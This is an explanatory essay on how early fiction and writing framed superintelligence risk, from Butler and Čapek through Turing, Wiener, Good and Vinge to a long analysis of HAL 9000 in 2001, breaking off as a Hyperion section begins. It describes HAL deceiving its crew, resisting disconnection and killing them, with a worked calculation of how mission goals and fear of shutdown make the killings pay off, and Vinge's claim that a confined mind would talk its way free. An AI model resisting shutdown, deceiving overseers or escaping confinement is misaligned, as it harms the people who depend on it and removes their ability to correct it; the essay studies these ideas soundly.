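# Hostile or benign machine superintelligence: how 2001, Hyperion and Kurzweil framed the early debate on AI risk

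## How the question of dangerous machine minds arose

A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Long before anyone studied the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as a research subject, people argued about how a superintelligent machine would treat them. They did so mostly in novels, plays, films and popular books about the future, and occasionally in lectures and scientific journals. People now ask the same question about working AI systems, especially language models, which developers train on large amounts of text, including fiction, to produce text and carry out tasks.

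A superintelligence might be benign and aim to help people, hostile and aim to harm them, or indifferent to them. An indifferent one may hurt people while pursuing other aims, much as a road crew destroys an ants' nest. A machine's attitude toward people does not determine how it affects them, since a benign one can do great damage by mistake and an indifferent one may happen to leave them alone.

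Part of the early disagreement comes from framing, the way a story or argument sets up a question, including which outcomes and causes it makes easy to imagine. A play about a revolt of artificial servants makes it easy to imagine machines that resent their masters. It also encourages anthropomorphism, assuming without grounds that a machine has human motives such as pride, envy or gratitude. A fable about a magic broom that will not stop fetching water suggests a different danger, a machine that does exactly what it is told. Both kinds of story circulated before computers existed, and the scientists who first wrote about dangerous machines knew them well.

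### A letter from New Zealand and a play from Prague

In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler was a young Cambridge graduate with a sheep farm in New Zealand, where he had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He observed that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern far faster than any animal or plant had changed, and he proposed to regard them as a new kingdom of life. In this kingdom, machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection. Engineers also kept adding to the machines' power to regulate themselves, which he likened to intellect. He thought that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", who would rule the earth after humanity.

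Butler at first makes this sound rather pleasant. The machines would know no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and would keep people as people keep horses and dogs. They would be kind because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build the next generation. But he saw that this need would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and machinery was already making machinery. Later in the letter, however, he calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. If that is impossible, he adds, human servitude has already begun.

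It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical account of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, records that commentators still disagree over whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him. In a second letter to the same paper, in 1865, he described machines as extra limbs that people had added to their bodies for their own benefit. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines live on humanity like parasites, and commerce feeds them because people profit from every improvement. Within ten years, he had imagined machines as kind masters, as parts of ourselves and as parasites. The first letter already contains the idea of succession, the view that machines will replace humanity and that this may be acceptable or good, though perhaps only as a joke.

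The novelist George Eliot published a bleaker version in 1879. Her narrator foresees machines that repair and reproduce themselves and outlast humanity without being conscious. Butler suspected her of borrowing from *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* considers it perfectly possible that she reached the idea independently, since she had read Darwin within days of publication.

The idea of a revolt came with the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a company on an island mass-produces artificial workers who never tire. Čapek called them Robots, from *robota*, a word for forced labour. According to Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022), his brother Josef suggested the name. People in the play see the danger but fail to prevent it. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments want more Robots for their armies. The Robots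 kill every human being but one, then find that they cannot make more Robots because the formula was burned. Butler had given the machines' need of people as a reason to expect kindness. Čapek's Robots also need people, but they discover this too late for it to protect anyone.

A revolt on stage may not tell us much about machines. Čapek's Robots are artificial flesh, and their grievances are largely those of exploited workers. When critics in London made the Robots the centre of a public discussion, he answered that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", in a reply reproduced on Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R.* In a 1935 column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, he complained that the public now pictured them with metal limbs and cogwheels. Within about fifteen years, engineers had borrowed his word for machines he had never had in mind, and he had read, without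 much pleasure, of real steel robots that told the time and flew aeroplanes.

### Turing's switch and Wiener's bottle factory

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, took the idea of machine rule directly from Butler. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) traces this influence. Turing's 1950 paper on machine thinking lists the machine chapters of Butler's novel *Erewhon* among its references. His mother later wrote that the novel had "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine, though her recollection is weaker evidence than the reference list.

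Turing gave two talks for BBC radio in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May, he said that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by pigs or rats, but said this danger was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, written for a discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described.

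In Turing's argument, control passes to the machines because they think better than people, and he attributes neither hatred nor affection to them. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own standing, and finds them more utopian than despairing. The texts support this reading fairly well, since Turing expected humiliation but did not mention anyone dying. Treating his line about control as a prophecy of doom therefore adds something he did not say.

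Norbert Wiener was the first scientist to set out in detail how an obedient machine could ruin its owner. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it and must therefore remain under its maker's control. People had used this belief to dismiss Butler. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that kept a record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

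Wiener argued that a fast machine may finish its job before anyone understands what it is doing. To stop it in time, a person needs both a way to stop it and the knowledge that it needs stopping. He compared the machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his legs are. Wiener did not mention Turing's power switch, but his argument is a good answer to it, because a switch is useful only to someone who can tell when the strategic moment has come. He gave the example of a bottle factory instructed to maximise production, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Another machine might learn to wage war from war games. If the scoring in the games differs from what the country wants, the machine could lose the country while winning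 by the games' rules.

Wiener's rule for machines that act too fast for anyone to interfere was to make certain beforehand that the purpose given to the machine is "the purpose which we really desire". He was concerned with what is now called misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. He thought automation would carry out instructions as literally as magic does in stories such as the sorcerer's apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In Jacobs's tale, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son, who has been killed by factory machinery.

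Another worry in the same article is less convincing. Unlike the bottle factory warning, it assumes that a manufactured mind would have wishes of its own, which is disputed. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek slave who ends up managing his Roman master, but the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved.

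### Good's intelligence explosion

Unlike either man, I. J. Good asked what would happen once machines took over the design of machines. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

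Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with as much native intelligence as a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one that matched a baby. A little more money would buy a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He noticed that a "selfish" machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two to confer, perhaps by satellite, and connect themselves into a single machine. He guessed all this would happen in 1978. The essay's tone is playful, but unlike the 1959 report, it treats the machines' motives as an engineering detail.

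The famous version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. "Ultraintelligent machine" is his term for what later writers call a superintelligence. The argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
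4. Its successors could do the same in turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, a rapid run of improvements that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 is plausible, because if people could design the first machine, a far better designer ought to be able to improve on it. Step 4 needs an assumption that the definition does not supply. Suppose the first redesign raises the machine's ability by an amount g, and each later redesign brings r times the gain of the one before. The total gain is then g + gr + gr² + …. If r is less than 1, the total never exceeds g/(1 − r), so when r is one half, it is at most twice the first gain. The improvement continues without limit only if r is 1 or more. In 1965 Good called the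 explosion unquestionable but did not argue that r would be that high. In 1962 he had been more careful, allowing that machine intelligence might have a ceiling while reckoning it "odds on" that it did not. Even a ceiling might not be reassuring, since it could be far above human ability.

The proviso in step 5 requires the machine to explain how to control it as well as to obey, presumably because people could not work out unaided how to control something so much cleverer than they are. They would have to trust its explanation, and they would have reason to do so only if the machine were already docile. The same must hold for every successor, and Good declined to guess what principles machines would use to design those. The argument therefore assumes docility, and none of the five steps gives a reason to expect it. Still, Good was not a pessimist. His paper opens with the claim that human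 survival depends on building such a machine early.

Later retellings have often omitted the proviso, making Good's conditional promise seem unconditional. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the passage but ends the sentence at "need ever make", and Gizmodo has noted that others do the same.

Good then wrote that it was curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Science fiction soon drew on Good too, when the director Stanley Kubrick consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Journalists also drew on such stories. Four years before Kubrick's film, *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964) introduced readers of the business magazine *Fortune* to artificial intelligence through the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster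 and the androids of the science-fiction magazines.

### Vinge and the singularity

Vernor Vinge both taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science-fiction novels. He read his best-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's predicted dates, first 1978 and then some time in the twentieth century, have passed, but the period Vinge gave has not yet ended.

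A singularity, in this debate, is the point at which machine intelligence changes the world so much that earlier expectations fail. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in the 1950s for a break in human affairs brought on by accelerating technology. Vinge reserved it for the arrival of minds greater than human, and he thought nobody's models of the future would be any use after that. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later gave the word a different sense. Vinge saw four routes to such minds: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first clearly produces a mind separate from humanity. In the others, people are part of the new intelligence, so it is less clear who would be hostile to whom.

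Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing point about a separate ultraintelligent machine, which was that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that physical confinement would fail because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find some "helpful advice" that set it free. (At that speed, one day outside equals about 2,700 years of thinking.) Built-in rules, like those the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his robots, would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. Legal bans would only ensure that someone else built one first. He considered human extinction a possible result and was not sure it was the most frightening one.

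The point about competition doesn't depend on speculation about superhuman minds, since Čapek had already dramatized it with his shareholders and generals. The comparison with rabbits is weaker support, because rabbits did not design human beings. It leaves out the stage that Good's proviso concerns, when designers can still build things into a machine before it outgrows them. Vinge partly conceded this when he wrote that people, as the initiators, are free to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which nudge is the right one.

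He also described how he might be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. In that case, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off, and no machine would ever "wake up".

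Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effects of the prospect of superhuman intelligence. When they tried to work out what technology might do, they had begun to meet "an opaque wall across the future". A novelist cannot write the thoughts of a mind far beyond their own, and readers need characters whose motives they can follow, so fictional superintelligences tend to want things that people want.

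### The film, the novels and the forecasts

Four people produced the best-known works in the popular side of the debate, and they were not all in the same line of business:

- 1968: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, by the film director Stanley Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. One explanation of the killings is goal conflict, a state in which a machine cannot satisfy all its instructions at once.
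- 1989 and 1990: *Hyperion* and its sequel *The Fall of Hyperion*, by the novelist Dan Simmons, in which machine minds have a society and interests of their own.
- 1990, 1999, 2005 and 2024: *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, *The Singularity Is Near* and *The Singularity Is Nearer*, by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and non-fiction writer. Kurzweil expects a merger, in which people join with their machines so that there are no two sides to fight, an idea not far from Butler's letter of 1865.

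Kurzweil's books make predictions, many of them dated, that readers can check against events, which they can't do with HAL or Simmons's machines. Novelists and directors also need trouble for their plots, so fiction favors hostile and malfunctioning machines, even though these may not be more likely than benign ones in reality.

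## HAL 9000: why a machine without malice kills its crew

*2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in April 1968, and Clarke's novel of the same name followed that summer. Its computer, HAL 9000, runs the spaceship Discovery on a voyage to Jupiter (to Saturn in the novel). HAL talks in a mild, friendly voice, plays chess with the crew and watches them through red camera lenses. It also controls the doors, the air supply and the small pods the astronauts use for repairs. Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, while three colleagues lie in hibernation. HAL kills four of the five. It never expresses hatred of them, and nobody in the film explains why it killed them.

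### From a false alarm to four deaths

The trouble starts when HAL tells Bowman that it can't shake the suspicion that something about the mission is very odd. Bowman guesses that HAL is sounding him out for a psychological report on the crew. HAL agrees, and a moment later announces that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

Bowman fetches the unit and finds nothing wrong with it, so HAL suggests putting it back to see whether it fails. Mission Control approves, but adds that a twin HAL 9000 on Earth considers HAL's prediction a mistake. HAL replies that the discrepancy can only come from human error, as it always has before. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them and agree to disconnect it if the prediction turns out to be wrong, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

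When Poole goes outside to replace the unit, HAL attacks him with his own pod and cuts off his air. Bowman takes another pod to recover him and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL switches off the sleepers' life support; the film shows their deaths only through warning displays. HAL then refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and that the mission is too important for him to put at risk.

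Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and pulls out the modules of HAL's higher functions one by one. HAL pleads, says that it is afraid, and reverts to its earliest lessons, singing "Daisy Bell". An IBM computer had performed the same song with a synthesised voice in 1961, according to The Register's *2001* (2018). USC's *2001*, a scholarly commentary on the film, observes that human and computer have in effect traded places, since Bowman works almost silently while HAL begs for its life. A recorded briefing then plays and reveals that Discovery is following a radio signal that an alien object on the Moon sent towards Jupiter, and that only HAL had known this during the voyage.

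In Clarke's novel, Mission Control tells the astronauts that HAL needs to be disconnected, and HAL responds by breaking the radio link, according to the fiction database Machine Vision. When Bowman later starts to wake the hibernating crew members, HAL kills them by opening the airlocks. In both the novel and the film, nobody dies until HAL has learned that people may switch it off.

### Wounded pride or a forced lie

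Kubrick's explanation was psychological. He told Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar* that HAL went through an "acute emotional crisis" because it could not face proof that it was capable of error. He said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine cleverer than people and able to learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love and envy. Such a machine could then have a nervous breakdown, as HAL did. He had been more cautious in *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, an interview with Kloman that the *New York Times* printed in the month of the premiere. He said there that technologists thought emotions "may be" part of such machines, as a short cut to forming attitudes.

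Nathan Abrams, a film historian who worked through Kubrick's papers, found a screenplay from February 1966 that already describes HAL as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". Kubrick seems to have written most of it without Clarke, according to *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017). One draft has a second HAL, which tells Bowman during the disconnection that he is doing the right thing and introduces itself as HAL's friend. According to Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, the second HAL was there to explain what the first was doing. Had Kubrick kept it, audiences would have heard that explanation and seen a well-behaved machine mind beside the murderous one.

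Kubrick cut the second HAL and the narrator. Abrams recounts that Kubrick was still working on the narration in 1967, before he threw it out along with much of the dialogue. Kubrick told Gelmis that ambiguity was unavoidable in a film that worked mostly without words.

Clarke's novel is far more explicit. HAL's makers built it to be truthful, but officials on Earth have ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole, so its goals conflict. According to the LitCharts study guide to *2001*, Clarke describes how lying wears HAL down and leads it to make errors. HAL might still have coped if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. It equates disconnection with death, so it defends itself, intending to take over the mission afterwards under an existing emergency plan.

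In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which became a film in 1984, Clarke made the contradictory orders central and traced them to officials in Washington. HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, says in the film that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie" and became paranoid because it did not know how.

Writing about the sequel, Mind Matters (2026) questions how a loop in a computer's programming would lead it to conclude that it should kill the crew. The objection is fair if contradictory orders are the whole explanation, since a computer given such orders might instead freeze, ask for help, or reveal the secret. But the novel also includes the threat of disconnection and the plan for continuing the mission without a crew, which make killing look useful to HAL. Mind Matters omits both when it reduces Clarke's own version to a guilty conscience and a cover-up.

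Kubrick's explanation has a different gap, because he did not tell Gelmis what caused the mistake that set off HAL's crisis over its own fallibility. It also makes the deaths of the three sleepers puzzling, since they knew nothing about HAL's error and could not have humiliated it. The killings make more sense if HAL is protecting the mission, or itself, from anyone who might wake up and disconnect it.

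The film contains evidence for both men's explanations. HAL's insistence that no computer of its type has ever made an error fits wounded pride, as The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* points out. The false alarm comes seconds after HAL has hinted at the secret it is keeping, which fits Clarke's explanation. The novel can't settle what the film means, however. Kubrick told Gelmis that Clarke wrote it before seeing the whole film, working from their early treatment, the later script material and some of the unedited footage.

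The explanations are also fairly compatible. Secrecy could have caused the error, pride could have kept HAL from admitting it, and the plan to disconnect HAL could have led it to kill the crew. They differ on where the blame lies. If Kubrick was right that a clever enough machine must have emotions, then anyone who builds one risks a breakdown. In Clarke's version, the officials could have prevented the deaths by letting HAL tell the truth. Neither version resembles the Robots' uprising in Čapek's play. HAL's actions look like "a malfunction more than a mutiny" (Szczerbakiewicz, 2026, *Daisy, Daisy, I’m Crazy*).

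### What the experts told Kubrick

Kubrick claimed that most advanced computer theorists agreed with him about emotional machines, so it matters whom he had asked. In September 1965 he sent his colleague Roger Caras a memo, reproduced in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, asking for someone to be on hand to advise on dialogue and jargon for the computer scenes. He wondered whether IBM might lend him one. IBM did supply equipment and designs. On 31 August 1966, about two months after he finished filming with the actors, Kubrick asked Caras whether the company knew that a main theme was "a psychotic computer". In the reply, which Abrams quotes, Caras said he had told IBM plainly that HAL causes deaths, and that IBM had no objection as long as nobody connected its name with the failure.

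Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the adviser people mention most. He described his role modestly in Web of Stories' 2011 recording *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. He recalled that Kubrick first asked him about computer graphics, hoping to make much of the film with them. Kubrick found that human animators did it better, and artists drew the flickering displays by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that their voices would be very good but that they probably wouldn't understand much of what they were saying.

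Minsky said in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron* that Kubrick "wouldn't tell me the plot", so Minsky knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. He did hear something about the action, and he sketched mechanical hands for the pod on the back of an envelope. Kubrick built them exactly as drawn. Minsky said in *I created part of 2001* that the work took about three days.

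Others have given him a much larger part:

- David Stork, who edited *HAL's Legacy*, a collection of expert essays about the computer, thought that only Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing.
- History Hit's *The Legacy of Hal 9000* credits Minsky with HAL's behaviour as well as its design.
- The roboticist Hans Moravec believed that HAL reflected Minsky's ideas about machines surpassing people, as he wrote in Carnegie Mellon's *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book*.

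Minsky may have influenced the film indirectly, since Clarke knew him and had long been interested in the subject. But he can hardly have designed HAL's behaviour without knowing the character's story. HAL's appearance also has more than one possible source. Museum of the Moving Image's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000* reports his advice that such a computer would consist of many black boxes. The museum also owns a 1965 message to Kubrick from Con Pederson, who worked on the film's effects. Pederson had followed up suggestions from Max Palevsky, the head of a computer company, and concluded that computers would shrink to "little featureless magic boxes" within about ten years. The museum's *The Design of HAL 9000* quotes the message and notes that HAL was still called Athena then.

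I. J. Good's contribution is less clear. Virginia Tech's obituary, *In Memoriam* (2009), says that he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific issues. On a blog, the university's archivists date the consulting to before his move to America that year and suggest that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. If the Hollywood date is right, he came too late to affect the acting in HAL's scenes, because Kubrick had finished with the actors in June 1966. He could still have influenced the narration, which Kubrick later dropped. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* says only that he "must have seemed the obvious man" to consult, given his paper on ultraintelligent machines. A Slashdot discussion (2005) quotes a newspaper report that he gave an interview for a filmed prologue, in which he suggested that computers might have personality traits.

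The novel itself gives firmer evidence of where Clarke's picture of an intelligent machine came from. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Clarke used the names of Good and Minsky to explain how HAL came to think. In the story, the two have found a way to grow artificial brains through learning. Their method doesn't explain why HAL would kill anyone.

The prologue was to be ten minutes of interviews with scientists and other experts. Kubrick cut it after a screening for studio executives, but Scraps from the Loft has published partly edited transcripts, in which the interviewees disagree sharply about machines. F. C. Durant, a spaceflight specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, thought that machines built to feel pain and pleasure might develop neuroses as people do. The physicist Gerald Feinberg doubted that a superintelligent machine would ever decide to get rid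 of people. He argued that machines have no motives of their own and would have to get them from outside, presumably from us. The physicist Freeman Dyson did not expect electronic machines to come anywhere near a human mind.

None of these three was a computer theorist, so their views don't refute what Kubrick said about computer theorists. Feinberg's point is still a good reply to the idea that intelligence must bring envy and fear with it. But it offers little reassurance about HAL, because in Clarke's version the problem came from the instructions people gave it.

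### A worked example of goal conflict

Simple arithmetic can show how a machine might reach HAL's decision without anger. The calculation below is a reconstruction, as neither Kubrick nor Clarke gave HAL's reasoning in numbers.

Suppose that HAL has just read the astronauts' lips and sees two options. It can let them disconnect it, or it can kill the crew. Let M be the value HAL puts on completing the mission, and c the value it puts on the crew's lives taken together. Let p be the chance, in HAL's estimate, that disconnection would ruin the mission. To keep things simple, suppose also that killing the crew makes the mission safe. Letting the astronauts go ahead then costs pM on average, and killing them costs c. HAL kills when

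pM > c.

Suppose HAL values the mission at M = 100 and the crew's lives at c = 20, and puts the chance that disconnection would ruin the mission at p = 0.3. Disconnection then has an expected loss of 30 and killing the crew a loss of 20, so HAL kills them. It does this even though it thinks the mission would probably survive disconnection, because any p above c/M, here 0.2, is enough. HAL still values the crew's lives at a fifth of the mission, and would not harm them for a gain smaller than that.

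Clarke's HAL also dreads being switched off for its own sake. If s is the value HAL places on avoiding that, the condition becomes pM + s > c. With s = 10, the design changes below have quite different effects.

| Design | Cost of disconnection (pM + s) | Cost of killing (c) | Does HAL kill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL as described | 30 + 10 = 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Higher value on lives, c = 50 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 50 | No |
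| No secrecy order, p = 0.05 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 20 | No |
| No fear of disconnection, s = 0 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 20 | Yes |
| No stake of any kind in staying on | 0 | 20 | No |

Raising c to 50 prevents killing only if HAL puts p at 0.4 or lower. To rule out killing at every value of p, the designers would have to set c to at least 110, the combined weight of the mission and the fear of disconnection.

Dropping the secrecy order would lower p, since Bowman and Poole would know the purpose of the voyage and could finish it themselves. On Clarke's account, it would also remove the strain that led HAL to raise the false alarm, so the astronauts would no longer have that reason to disconnect HAL.

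A machine can resist being switched off without any instinct for survival. HAL's mission alone would give it enough reason to stay on, even if it had no fear of disconnection. To remove this motive completely, the designers would have to make HAL value being switched off exactly as much as staying on, whatever happened to the mission afterwards. That would make HAL safer, but it would also leave HAL with no reason to warn someone about to unplug it by accident.

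HAL could also have told the astronauts the secret and asked them to reconsider. If the penalty for breaking the order had been 5, and the truth had satisfied the astronauts, this option would have had by far the lowest penalty. HAL never tries it. In the terms of the example, it treats secrecy as a rule it may never break, and the deaths of the crew as a penalty it may accept. If HAL had instead treated protecting the crew as the unbreakable rule and revealing the secret as an acceptable penalty, everyone would have survived, whatever numbers it gave to the rest.

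HAL's estimate of p, the risk to the mission if it is disconnected, is also suspect. HAL had just misjudged the antenna unit, and the error that gave the astronauts a reason to disconnect it is also a reason to distrust its forecast. HAL thought the mission too important to leave to Bowman, but in the film he reaches Jupiter without it. That one success does not prove that the risk was small.

The arithmetic only partly explains the story. It starts after the false alarm, which it doesn't explain, and the numbers are arbitrary. Kubrick's HAL is in the middle of a breakdown and may not be calculating at all. But the example shows that the killings don't require a breakdown, which answers Mind Matters' question about how a conflict of orders could end in murder.

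### Whether HAL could be guilty of murder

If HAL had reasons for choosing to kill, it might seem to deserve blame as a person would. Dennett and Stork (2020) consider how a court might treat HAL in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote the main essay in the 1990s for *HAL's Legacy*, and Stork added an introduction.

Dennett begins with a repairman who died at a Kawasaki factory in Japan in 1981, when a malfunctioning robot arm pushed him against a machine that crushed him. Machines kill workers every day, but Dennett thinks a Philadelphia newspaper reported this accident because people imagine that a robot might have a mind and evil intentions. Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. The killer need not feel remorse or anything else, so a lack of feeling does not by itself exempt a machine.

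Dennett calls Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, an intentional system. People can predict and explain what it does by treating it as a rational player with beliefs and desires. That is enough to credit Deep Blue with the win, but not enough to hold it morally responsible. He argues that responsibility also requires thoughts about one's own thoughts and desires about one's own desires. HAL seems to qualify. It notices that a situation is new to it, complains of a suspicion it can't put out of its mind, and is capable of deceit.

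It would also need to know enough about human life to understand what it was doing. Dennett expected a future HAL to get that knowledge through years of learning in a body, and he backed Cog, a humanoid robot then being built at MIT. Language models have since learned a great deal about human life from text, without a body. This weakens his forecast more than his argument, because he said a body was necessary in practice, not in principle.

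Having established that HAL could be guilty, Dennett goes through the excuses that courts accept from people.

One defence of HAL is insanity. Its designers may have given it states that, like emotions, direct its attention and set its priorities. A sudden fault or the stress of the mission could have made these states go wrong. If so, HAL deserves a verdict of diminished responsibility, as a person would. This defence fits Kubrick's explanation best.

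**Brainwashing.** Clarke wrote that HAL had been "trained for his mission", and Dennett asks when training becomes indoctrination. His test is whether the agent can still respond to reasons and new evidence. HAL's mistake about the antenna is the only sign that it could not, and Dennett finds the story around that mistake weak. A computer that uses heuristics, short cuts that usually succeed, takes chances and must sometimes be wrong. He quotes Turing's remark that a machine which people expect to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent". HAL and its makers were therefore wrong from the beginning to believe that it was perfect.

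**Duress and self-defence.** Unlike the other two, this defence assumes that HAL was thinking clearly and had an overwhelming reason to act. Dennett would call the disconnection an assault rather than attempted murder, because Bowman removed HAL's memory units without destroying them, so they could be put back. But HAL may not have understood that. Clarke describes HAL as facing an "unimaginable state of unconsciousness", and its trainers might be to blame for never telling it that the state was reversible.

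Self-defence is a better justification for killing Poole than for killing the three sleeping crew members. Poole had agreed to disconnect HAL, depending on the result of a test he was on his way to carry out. The other three had agreed to nothing, and in the film they are still unconscious when HAL kills them. It would be hard to argue that killing them because they might take sides later was self-defence.

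Dennett offers one more argument in HAL's defence, which is close to the arithmetic of pM and c. If HAL believed that its disconnection would endanger the whole mission, it faced the same dilemma as a person who has devoted their life to a cause. Dennett asks what he would do if he thought the mission mattered more than anything else, but he gives no verdict. He ends by quoting a passage from the novel in which HAL decides to remove the source of its frustrations "without rancor" and without pity. Many people have killed for a cause in that spirit, and courts have not usually excused them for it.

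Stork was less worried about guilty machines. He expected that for quite some time the guilty minds that mattered would be those of power-hungry people who use AI.

### Danger in one trusted machine

Bowman and Poole have Turing's power switch, and they know when to use it, which Wiener feared people would not. The twin computer on Earth catches HAL's error, and the astronauts agree on a sensible test before doing anything drastic. Their plan fails because HAL finds out about it while it still controls the air and the doors. They also needed a machine that could not act against them before they switched it off, or one that did not want to.

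USC's commentary treats the killings and the disconnection as a warning that computers become more dangerous as they become more sophisticated. Clarke's explanation supports only part of that. HAL needs to be sophisticated to read lips and plan an ambush, but it plans the ambush because of its orders, and it can carry it out because the crew depends on a single system. A much simpler computer running life support could have killed the hibernating crew members through an ordinary fault. Čapek's play had encouraged people to look for resentment in their machines, and after HAL they could also consider what a polite and helpful machine had been told to do and how much control they had given it. Researchers have since given language models similarly conflicting instructions to see how they behave.

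The story makes other dangers of AI harder to imagine. Although Kubrick consulted Good, the film shows no intelligence explosion. HAL designs no successor and is not a superintelligence in any strong sense, since one man defeats it, even without his space helmet. Its failure is also easy to recognise, because it makes a false prediction, refuses an order and kills crew members. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had no such warning, because his machine seemed to be doing its job. The film also keeps the officials who ordered the lie almost entirely off screen, so viewers are more likely to remember HAL's red lens than the officials' role.

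The story also lacks the competition that worried Vinge, since Discovery carries one computer with one mission, and nobody is trying to build a faster one. HAL has no other machines to side with, and apart from its fear of being switched off, it wants only what its makers asked it to want. Clarke discussed real thinking machines separately, in an essay of the same year.

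## Hyperion: machine minds with interests of their own

Unlike HAL, a single computer on one ship, the machine minds in Dan Simmons's novels form a whole society. They left human control long ago and cannot agree on what to do with people. *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) tell a single story. *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) are set almost three centuries later and overturn much of what the first two books seemed to settle.

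The first story takes place in the 29th century. People believe that a black hole destroyed Earth, and live on about two hundred worlds under a government called the Hegemony. Seven pilgrims travel to the planet Hyperion to meet the Shrike, a creature of metal blades that moves through time and impales its victims on a huge tree. On the way they tell one another why they came, in the manner of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. One of them, the private detective Brawne Lamia, has learned a good deal about the machine society, the TechnoCore (or Core), from a client named Johnny. He is a "cybrid" made by the Core, an AI in a human body with a personality reconstructed from the poet John Keats.

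### What the Core gives and what it takes

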